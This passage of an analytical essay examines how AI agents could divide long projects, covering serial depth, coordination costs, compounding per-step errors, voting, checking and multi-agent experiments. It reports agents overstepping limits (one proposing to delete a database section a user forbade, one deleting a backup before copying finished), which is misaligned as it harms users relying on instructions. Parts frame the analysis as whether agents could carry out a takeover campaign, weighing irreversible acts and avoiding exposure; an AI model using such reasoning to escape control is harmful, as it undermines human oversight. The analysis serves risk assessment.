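| Serial depth | 1,000 hours | 168 hours |
| Longest indivisible piece | 1 hour | 167 hours |

The relay is six times as deep, but the other project needs a worker who can stay with a problem 167 times as long.

For the relay, an AI workforce needs agents that can do one-hour tasks and leave good notes. They also have to be very reliable, since one bad step can spoil all the later ones. Only one can work at a time, so the only way to finish sooner is for each to work faster. At ten times human speed, agents running day and night would finish in 100 hours, or about four days. Handovers add to the total. If each worker needs fifteen minutes to read the notes before starting, the relay takes 1,250 hours at human speed instead of 1,000, unless the next worker can read most of the notes in advance.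 Cutting work into smaller pieces can therefore let less capable agents do it but also make it slower.

The second project needs at least one agent that can handle a month-long task. A million one-hour agents could do all the later work in an hour, but they couldn't start it because none of them could complete the month-long task that comes first. Running many copies of a somewhat weaker agent on that task might work, but only if the copies fail for different reasons and there is a way to recognize a correct answer. The other 1,000 agents can be far less capable, so the average ability of a workforce may matter less than the ability of its best member.

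### The cost of coordination

Brent's bound leaves out the time processors spend communicating, and for people that time can determine how fast a project goes. Fred Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, drew on that experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he stated what is now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In a passage that Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes, a manager whose three programmers have fallen behind wants to add six more. The newcomers need training, the team has to divide the work again, and testing the whole system takes longer. Brooks expects the product to be worse and later than if the original three had continued with a new schedule.

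Part of the trouble is that the number of conversations grows faster than the team. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A team of four has 6 pairs, and a team of 10,000 has almost 50 million.

Suppose each pair on the 300-person-year project has to spend an hour talking. With p workers, each person spends p − 1 hours in conversation. At 2,000 working hours a year, the project then takes roughly

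0.5 + 300/p + p/2,000 years

The best team has about 775 people and takes 1.3 years. A team of 10,000 takes 5.5 years, longer than a team of 100.

Real organizations avoid this by not having everyone talk to everyone. If 10,000 workers are in groups of ten, each with a manager, and the managers are grouped the same way, up to a single person at the top, the organization has only 11,110 links. Nobody deals regularly with more than eleven others. This hierarchy saves labor but adds to the serial depth, because a question from one end of the organization to the other may have to pass along eight links, and so may the answer. If each link takes half a day, the exchange takes eight working days, and any job that depends on the answer has to wait.

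Fixed interfaces reduce the number of questions workers have to ask each other. The developers of a shop's checkout page and of its stock system can agree at the start on how the page will ask whether an item is available. After that, neither side needs to know how the other's program works. This only helps if the agreement is good, because changing it later means interrupting everyone who relied on it. Brooks thought having a system architect was the most important step toward a coherent design. But choosing the interfaces is part of the planning, which Cotra guesses might take two months for a six-month project.

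### Which of these costs shrink for AI copies

Recruiting more AI agents takes almost no time if the computing power is available. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, a week after its effort began, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It used as many as 10,000 agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

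New agents could also need much less training than new employees. A scaffold can save everything an agent has read and written, then start a hundred copies with that same information. This removes most of the training that Brooks worried about, as long as what the copies need to know fits within the amount of text the model can take in at once.

Messages between agents are faster too. If each conversation on the 300-person-year project took 36 seconds rather than an hour, the best team would grow to about 7,750 members and finish in about 0.58 years, close to the minimum. Making conversations a hundred times shorter makes the best team only ten times larger, because the number of pairs still grows with the square of the team's size. An agent that receives 10,000 messages also has to work out which ones matter.

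Copying an agent is also much easier than merging two. Two copies that start with the same knowledge but work on different parts of a project will learn different things. The only simple way to combine what they have learned is for them to write notes and read each other's, as people do. If their decisions conflict, someone has to choose between them and redo some of the work. Agents shorten the work of dividing a project well and testing whether the parts work together only to the extent that they are better or faster at it than people. Waiting for a factory to deliver an order takes as long for agents as for people.

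### Are some problems impossible to speed up?

Some work only looks as if it has to happen in order. One person adding up a list of 1,000 numbers does 999 additions, each of which uses the previous total. But 500 people can each add two of the numbers, 250 can then add pairs of the results, and so on until they reach the answer after ten rounds. Brent proved that, with enough processors, any arithmetic expression containing n numbers can be evaluated in at most about 4 log₂ n steps, however deeply its brackets are nested. For 1,000 numbers, that is about 40 steps instead of 999, though it may require up to ten times as many operations. Serial depth therefore depends on the method used to reach a goal, and extra labor sometimes makes it possible to use a method with fewer serial steps.

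Other problems seemingly can't be sped up this way. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) calls a problem inherently sequential if an ordinary computer can solve it in a reasonable time, but no reasonable number of processors can solve it dramatically faster. "Reasonable" means that the time or number of processors grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. "Dramatically faster" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of log n.

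The main candidates for inherently sequential problems are the P-complete problems. A dramatically faster parallel method for any one of them would yield one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. The standard example is working out the final output of a network of logic gates, where each gate needs the results of earlier ones. In 1995, nobody had proved that any problem was inherently sequential, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) still had to assume that such problems exist, as most researchers believe.

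Liu and colleagues argue that many important problems in machine learning are of this kind, including mathematical reasoning and predicting how physical objects will move. If so, progress requires more steps in sequence, and adding more computers working side by side isn't enough. They compare the problem to Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard one each square depends on the others. They also cite results on four sets of math problems, where a model that reasoned at greater length did better than a majority vote among shorter attempts that used the same total amount of text.

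Those results are good evidence against replacing a long train of thought with a vote, but much weaker evidence against teams, because the attempts in a vote never build on each other. In a relay, each agent continues from where the last one stopped, so the relay can carry out as many steps in sequence as a single agent could. An inherently sequential problem limits how many workers can usefully work at the same time, but different workers can still do successive steps.

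The theorems also don't measure the serial depth of an organization's work. They concern the hardest cases of a problem and how the time grows as the cases get larger. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel method may handle most of the cases that arise in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. An organization faces one particular case, rarely needs the perfect answer, and can often switch to an easier goal. The theorems also count computing steps, which are a poor guide to how long an organization's work takes. A computer can work through a chain of a billion logic gates in seconds, while a building permit may take months and involve hardly any computation. Measuring the depth of a real campaign requires listing its jobs and waits and adding up the longest chain, as Kelley and Walker did for the chemical plant.

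## Can short, fallible steps be chained into a long campaign?

A project's serial depth gives its fastest possible time if every job succeeds on the first attempt. But agents often fail, and a long chain gives them many chances to. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. To have an even chance, the agent would need an error rate of at most about one in 1,440 steps. A plan with a million steps would require a rate of at most about one in 1.4 million.

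By the same arithmetic, small improvements in per-step accuracy let an agent complete much longer chains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the length of chain that an agent has an even chance of finishing as ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting one step right. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show up on an ordinary test, makes the chain ten times longer.

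These figures assume that an agent is equally likely to fail at every step and that nobody corrects mistakes. A long campaign's chance of success depends on how wrong those assumptions are.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a version of the first assumption for METR's tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so h works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two such days.

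On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours could therefore do 13-hour tasks with 80% reliability, but only 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability. The model fit METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

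A constant failure rate never fit the data perfectly. It predicts 80% horizons three times shorter than the 50% ones, but Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter. The people METR tested also did better on long tasks than a constant rate would allow. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

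In February 2026, Ord stopped assuming that an agent's failure rate is constant during a task. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data, which added a second number, k, to describe how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the agent gets further if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a k of 0.37.

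The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but an enormous one far from it. The last column of this table uses METR's curve with the earlier slope of 0.86.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 100 times the horizon | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 53 |

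Ord notes that METR's data can't show whether the falling-rate curve or METR's own curve is right, although the two curves give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 20.

It isn't clear that the failure rate falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't settle this. Suppose that an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but that its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. If all the tasks had the same constant rate, 72% at one hour would mean about 4% at ten. Nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind, which makes it seem to become more reliable during a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

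Running an agent on the same task several times can help show whether its failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice in a row is as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, two successes should be less likely than that, and if it rises, more likely. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear signs of a falling rate. The rate seemed to rise for the five most capable models in METR's older data. It also seemed to rise for most of the leading models in the newer data, but not when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had actually timed people. These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that the runs are independent. A rising rate could mean either that mistakes pile up during a task or that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

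This matters for dividing work because the failure rate resets with each new agent. An agent might have a 50% chance of finishing a ten-hour job that could instead be split among ten agents working an hour each in turn. If the failure rate falls over time (a k of 0.6), perhaps because agents that get through the first hour have understood the job, the relay succeeds only 18% of the time. If the rate is constant, the relay's chance is still 50%, and if it rises (a k of 1.5), the relay succeeds 80% of the time. Splitting a job may therefore help or harm by itself. It helps more reliably by letting other agents check or redo each piece.

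### Voting on every step

Extra agents can reduce errors by doing the same step independently and taking the majority answer. If three independent copies are each right 99% of the time, the majority is wrong on at most 0.03% of steps, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% with one copy to 74%. With five copies, that chance is about 99%.

The copies must fail independently for this to work. Suppose that 0.2% of the steps mislead every copy in the same way. Then however many copies vote, the chance of completing 1,000 steps can't exceed 0.998^1000, or about 14%. Copies of the same model have the same training, so they probably share many weaknesses. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Those figures are for whole tasks, though,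 and copies may share fewer mistakes on very small steps.

The best demonstration of voting is an experiment by researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that attempted the whole puzzle alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, and almost never with many more.

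Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. At least three agents answered at each step, and the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the wrong answer wins with a lead of k votes is

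1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If each vote is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes lets a mistake through about once in 970,000 steps, so a million-step run succeeds about a third of the time. A lead of four lets one through about once in 96 million steps, and the run succeeds 99% of the time. Each vote added to the lead makes mistakes about 100 times rarer, so the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The model in the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, made a mistake on the order of once in a thousand steps, so a lead of three was enough, and the system made no mistakes in the entire run.

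It also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong around 10% of the time, usually because the agent had become confused and gone around in circles. Such answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but without the filter, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would have been if mistakes were independent. Even with the filter, one step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason, and a few steps that every agent got wrong would have ruined the run.

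Voting on every step took more than three million answers, but voting less often would have cost far more. The experiment counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly. An agent that is 99% accurate per step almost never gets 1,000 moves in a row right, so a system that voted only once every 1,000 moves would have to discard thousands of attempts for each correct vote. By the paper's formula, a million-step run would then cost more than 10,000 times as much. Sinha and colleagues had models carry out many steps before giving an answer, and found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could manage.

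The puzzle is an unusually favorable case. The researchers put a known procedure for solving it in every prompt. The position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs to know, so no agent spends time catching up. Each step has one correct answer, which makes votes easy to count, and a short computer program could have solved the whole puzzle. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan, and leaves planning and generating ideas for later work. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues took a small step toward dividing a project whose parts nobody has listed. They let agents decide how to split a problem and vote on the split, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

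The extra agents improved reliability but not speed. Each move could start only after the previous one was finished, so the serial depth was still more than a million steps.

### Checking and trying again

Most work has no single right answer for agents to vote on, but someone may still be able to tell whether a finished piece is good. If so, an agent that fails can redo that piece. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours would complete a 1,000-hour job in a single run with probability 2^−100, which is effectively zero. If the job is split into 100 pieces of 10 hours each, with a perfect check after each one, the agent needs two attempts per piece on average, so the whole job takes about 2,000 hours of labor, twice the minimum.

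Shorter pieces waste less work when an attempt fails, but they mean more handovers. In the last column of this table, each attempt also needs two hours for reading notes and checking.

| Length of each piece | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected labor | With two extra hours per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 1,070 hours | 3,220 hours |
| 5 hours | 71% | 1,410 hours | 1,980 hours |
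| 10 hours | 50% | 2,000 hours | 2,400 hours |
| 20 hours | 25% | 4,000 hours | 4,400 hours |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 1,024,000 hours | 1,044,000 hours |

With that overhead, the most efficient pieces are a little under half as long as the agent's 50% horizon. Somewhat longer pieces take only a little more work overall, but pieces ten times as long as the horizon take hundreds of times more. If a project contains one piece that nobody can cut below 100 hours, this agent would need about 1,000 attempts on average to complete it.

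Failed attempts also take time. If ten agents try each 10-hour piece at once, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the project has a 91% chance of finishing in 1,000 working hours with no piece needing a second round. This takes 10,000 hours of labor, so a group with plenty of cheap agents can finish faster by running redundant attempts.

All of this assumes a perfect checker. If the checker lets through one in a hundred bad pieces, about 1% of the 10-hour pieces it accepts are bad, and the chance that all 100 are good is only 37%. Errors now compound over the chain at a rate set by the checker instead of the agent. If an agent fails a certain piece every time, the project stops there unless someone can split the piece differently or give it to a different model.

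The success rate of one person or agent in one unaided attempt is a poor guide to what an organization can finish. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the curve METR fitted to its human testers gives them a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task and, if it continues, about 3% on a month-long one. METR thinks the testers had too little incentive to finish the longest tasks. Even so, companies complete month-long software jobs all the time, which suggests how much employees gain from asking colleagues for help, testing their work and getting another week when something goes wrong.

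### How long runs go wrong

A checker needs to know what kinds of mistakes to look for, and an agent's own earlier mistakes can cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and everything the model needed to remember was in the text in front of it. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But when it had to answer immediately, the largest model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

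The researchers then rewrote the record of the first turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect after a record without mistakes, but they also got worse when the record contained mistakes. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text to match what came before, and a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more of them.

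Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the strongest models of late 2026 also reason before they answer, earlier mistakes are probably a smaller obstacle than they were. For models that don't reason, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. New agents in a relay would start without those turns, so they would get the same benefit as long as the notes passed to them aren't full of mistakes.

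In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on more realistic tasks, which involved websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened the tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. Success held up fairly well at first and then fell sharply. The drop came after only a few added subtasks on websites, and later in databases and operating systems.

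Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven types, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40. About 72.5% of the failures arose as the agent worked, when it misread its surroundings or instructions, planned badly, or built on an earlier mistake. The other 27.5% came from the agent's design, and included limited memory, false assumptions, and forgetting a rule that was still in the text it could see. In one example, a user told an agent never to touch the payments section of a database, and much later the agent proposed deleting part of it. In another, an early table wrongly included deleted records, which inflated the results of every later analysis that used it.

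Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix this, and that agents need better planning, memory and checks during a task. The experiment is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because its main comparison used GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both more than a year old by then. It also tested agents working alone. Some of its longer tasks were several independent tasks joined together, which a scaffold could have given to different agents. A separate agent that knew only the rule about payments could also have caught that mistake. Planning errors are harder to catch this way, because they happen early and each later step can look correct.

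### Why easily checked software is different

Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research considers software tasks that need few new ideas and that an agent can check alone, easily and with few resources. In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 4, and thought that more than 100 was plausible. METR's figure was about 12 hours at the time, so a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or roughly a month and a half of work.

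Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write a set of tests and then spend a huge amount of effort improving its program until they pass. The agent may get confused or make a bad decision, but it can see from a failed test what needs fixing, so the mistake rarely ruins the project. The tests may contain mistakes too, so several agents can write them separately, or one can keep improving them. Greenblatt thinks this ability to recover from mistakes is why horizons on such tasks were already growing faster than exponentially.

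This fits what Kwa and colleagues saw when they read records of failed runs in 2025. Newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while older ones had repeated the action that failed. But the newer models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for information.

An agent has to be able to run the check itself, during the job. Some work is easy for a developer to grade in training but hard for the agent to judge while doing it, and Greenblatt thinks this work is much closer to hard-to-check work than to easy-to-check work. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, Greenblatt put horizons at a third to a half of METR's. If both estimates are right, the same agent's horizon could be 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of work than on another. The hard-to-check work would limit a campaign that mixed the two.

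The agents were also reliable only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizons. Greenblatt expected that, even by the end of 2026, the 90% horizon on these tasks would be hours or days, not months. And testing helped little when the agents needed ideas. On one AI research task, improving something experts had already optimized, they made about as much progress as a human would in a few days to a little over a week. They chose poorly among ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt said they lacked "taste" and "judgment", and thought these were improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities.

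The estimates come from one researcher's experience with a few projects and from other people's demonstrations, so the factor of 20 is very rough. The direction is much better supported, because METR's own results in late 2026 showed the same gap between work that a program can and can't score.

### What checking can't repair

Checking each step doesn't catch a wrong plan. The strategy that Meyerson and colleagues gave their agents works for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, the same agents could make 524,287 perfect moves, win every vote, and finish with the whole stack on the wrong peg. Checking the final position would reveal the mistake only after all the work was done. In a large campaign, the plan might depend on a guess about how a government would respond to a crisis, and the agents might not learn for months that the guess was wrong. They could compare plans and look for early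 signs of trouble, but both require the judgment that Greenblatt found weakest.

An unnoticed mistake can spread even if the plan is good. Suppose that in the 1,000-hour job, piece 10 is wrong, the checker accepts it, and the next 50 pieces depend on it. If someone finds the mistake at piece 60, the agents may have to redo about 1,000 hours of work, half of what the whole job should have taken. If nobody finds it, the job fails even though the agents all report success. Using a different model as the checker helps if it misses different mistakes. Testing the parts together at regular intervals also helps, but all the agents have to wait for the tests.

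Some steps can't be retried if they fail. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. When the move failed, there was nothing to restore. A check would have prevented this only if it came before the deletion. Agents can often protect themselves by practicing on a copy, keeping the old version or making a change in stages. These precautions don't work when the result depends on people who will react once and remember what happened. In a takeover attempt, exposure could be a mistake of this kind.

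A campaign's odds may therefore depend more on its irreversible acts than on its total number of steps. If a campaign has 20 irreversible acts, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is 36%, even if every other step goes perfectly. At 99% each, it is 82%. Agents could spend thousands of hours preparing for each act, or look for a route to power that requires fewer of them. But if they prepare by asking many copies of one model to predict how people will react, the copies may all make the same wrong prediction, and adding more copies would only make the agents more confident in it.

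## What do experiments show when work is cut up among people or among AI agents?

The calculations so far assume that a worker can pick up a piece of a project from notes, do it, and pass on something the next worker can use. Researchers have tested this on people and, mostly since 2025, on AI agents. The experiments are small and short, but they measure how much performance is lost in a handover.

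### Programming in ten-minute turns

Factored cognition is the idea of answering a large question by breaking it into questions so small that people who see little of the rest can answer them. If the large question is a hard physics problem, someone working on one part might not know that it concerns physics. Some AI safety researchers took up the idea because it is easier to train an AI to imitate ten minutes of a person's work than ten years of it. Many copies of such an AI might together do what no single copy could, but only if hard questions can be broken up this way.

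In the autumn of 2018, the research lab Ought ran a related experiment, a programming relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles solved by writing short programs. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player, who had not seen the work before, then took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until a program gave the right answer.

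The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so a solo player should have solved at least 32 in 48 hours. That comparison is too harsh on the relay, because only 25 of the problems got more than five players, and the 48 hours include work on chains that stopped early. The players were also new to relaying, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. Still, the average problem received 72 minutes of work, which is near the top of the range for one person.

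Much of the trouble came from catching up. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes, so the catching-up time c in the earlier formula equaled the shift T, and adding players achieved nothing. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code. To find it, a player would have needed to understand a fairly complicated program in ten minutes, which wasn't enough time.

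The relay worked best when a piece of the work made sense by itself. On one problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had written in the notes that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The next player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also began to label their notes and cross out dead ends so that their successors would know what to skip. Some in effect managed the project, spending their turns tidying the notes and writing down next steps.

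### What a written plan saves

In 2014, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues tested the effect of doing the managing in advance, in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*. They hired 22 freelance designers, usability researchers and programmers through an online marketplace and randomly assigned them to six teams. Each team had to turn a sketch of a party-planning app into a working web app, within 13 hours if possible.

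Three of the teams, the "flash teams", got a plan that divided the work into steps, such as drawing a mock-up, critiquing it, building a prototype and testing it with users. The plan listed who was responsible for each step, how long it should take, what they would receive and what they had to hand over. The other three teams had the same chat, shared folder and software, but had to make their own plans.

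The flash teams worked for 13 hours and 2 minutes on average, and the self-managed teams for 23 hours and 47 minutes. All six apps were of acceptable quality. Every flash team used less labor than every self-managed team. That is the strongest result possible with six teams, but it would happen by chance one time in 20. The self-managed teams wasted labor partly because people waiting for a colleague invented work for themselves, which Retelny and colleagues call "busy waiting". They also divided the job badly, for example by doing the final user test on a rough mock-up and never testing the working app.

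The plan saved labor more reliably than it saved time. The fastest team managed itself and finished in 12 hours and 24 minutes, though its members worked more than 29 hours in total. The 13-hour average also leaves out the researchers' work on writing the plan. They could write it in advance because designing an app follows a well-known sequence. If nobody has done a job before, writing the plan may be the hardest part.

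A follow-up study published in 2017 was closer to that situation. Three leaders who weren't experts in managing crowd workers each got a budget and six weeks to build a "flash organization". A medical student wanted an app that would let ambulance crews send patients' details ahead to the hospital. The other two wanted a storytelling card game and a web portal for planning a consulting firm's workshops. The organizations brought in 93 workers in total, and the software hired most of them within about 14 minutes each. They spent 3,261 hours on 639 tasks, and the median task took three hours. All three organizations finished, and outside experts judged the products acceptable.

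Crowd workers did more than a year and a half of one person's work, mostly in pieces that took an afternoon or less. The study had no comparison group, so it shows only that this is possible. The work also depended on people who stayed. The leaders followed their projects for the full six weeks and often rehired the same workers to avoid training new ones. The organizations revised their roles, tasks and teams 566 times, and about two-thirds of the changes came from the heads of individual teams, who could see problems that the leaders couldn't.

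### Two companies disagree

In 2025, two AI companies gave developers seemingly opposite advice about dividing work among agents. Anthropic described the system behind its Claude chatbot's research feature, in which a lead agent splits up a question, sends several subagents to search at the same time and combines what they find. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests.

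The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents typically used about four times as many. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* adds that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reading more text. But a single agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so dividing the work is one way to read more.

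Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, compares dividing a task among agents to a game of telephone, because important information gets lost. A subagent that receives only a short description of its task doesn't know what other agents have decided, so it has to guess. Cognition recommended giving each agent the full record of what the others had done, not just their messages. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes the post on an older design in which a large model described a change to a program and a small model carried it out. The small model often made the wrong change because of slight ambiguities in the instructions.

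Anthropic was mostly describing subagents that read, while Cognition was mostly describing agents that write. Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, which summarizes a comparison of the two posts, says that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Two agents can read different documents without interfering with each other, but if they write two parts of one program, each has to match the other's choices.

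Cognition later relaxed its advice. According to gu-log's *context-engineering*, ten months later it let other agents contribute ideas and criticism as long as only one agent did the writing. In Cognition's review tool, an agent that starts without the writer's context finds an average of two bugs in each proposed code change, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. So although missing context may handicap a writer, it may help a reviewer avoid repeating the writer's assumptions.

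### One agent against a team on the same budget

To test whether dividing the work helps by itself, researchers have to give the single agent and the team the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a program joins their answers together. In a centralized team, a lead agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralized team, the members debate with each other. A hybrid team has both a lead agent and conversations among the members. Each attempt had an average budget of about 4,800 tokens, or roughly 3,600 words of reasoning, which team members had to share.

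The teams did almost exactly as well as single agents on average across the six sets of tasks, but the results varied enormously between sets.

| Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | 44% |
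| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another the company's official filings and a third the material on its operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were much harder to divide. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and their messages to each other used up tokens that the agents needed for thinking.

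Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks, compared with 53% for single agents and 54% for centralized teams. So a lead agent that checked the work prevented most of the extra failures from dividing it, but didn't make the average team better than one agent. The independent teams had no way to outvote a bad answer, unlike the agents that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

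*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument for using a single agent. A summary can't contain more information about a problem than the original does, so if the total amount of thinking is the same, one agent that sees everything should do at least as well as several that pass summaries to each other. But this holds only if an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as the text it has to track gets longer. The Towers of Hanoi results suggest that it does fall, since single agents failed at the puzzle but a system that gave each agent one move solved it. An agent limited to 4,800 tokens probably never loses track, so Kim and colleagues' test mostly captured the drawbacks of dividing work and few of the benefits.

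Equal budgets are also a strict standard for judging whether agents could carry out a takeover. They help a company decide whether a team is worth the money, but a team that needs five times as many tokens as an ideal single agent may still be able to finish the project.

### Results with newer models

Kim and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. But the statistical effect behind it disappears under a stricter analysis that accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks.

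Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, using six smaller models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. A single agent talked to an airline, retail or telecom customer and changed records according to a written policy. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, a second used the database and a third gave advice on the policy. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. On average, its success rate was about 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

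The 28 points are partly due to a design flaw. The planning agent had no list of the database agent's commands, and about 13% of its orders to change a record named a command that didn't exist. Only a quarter of the orders went through exactly as written. In a small trial with the list included, that share rose to 72%, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment.

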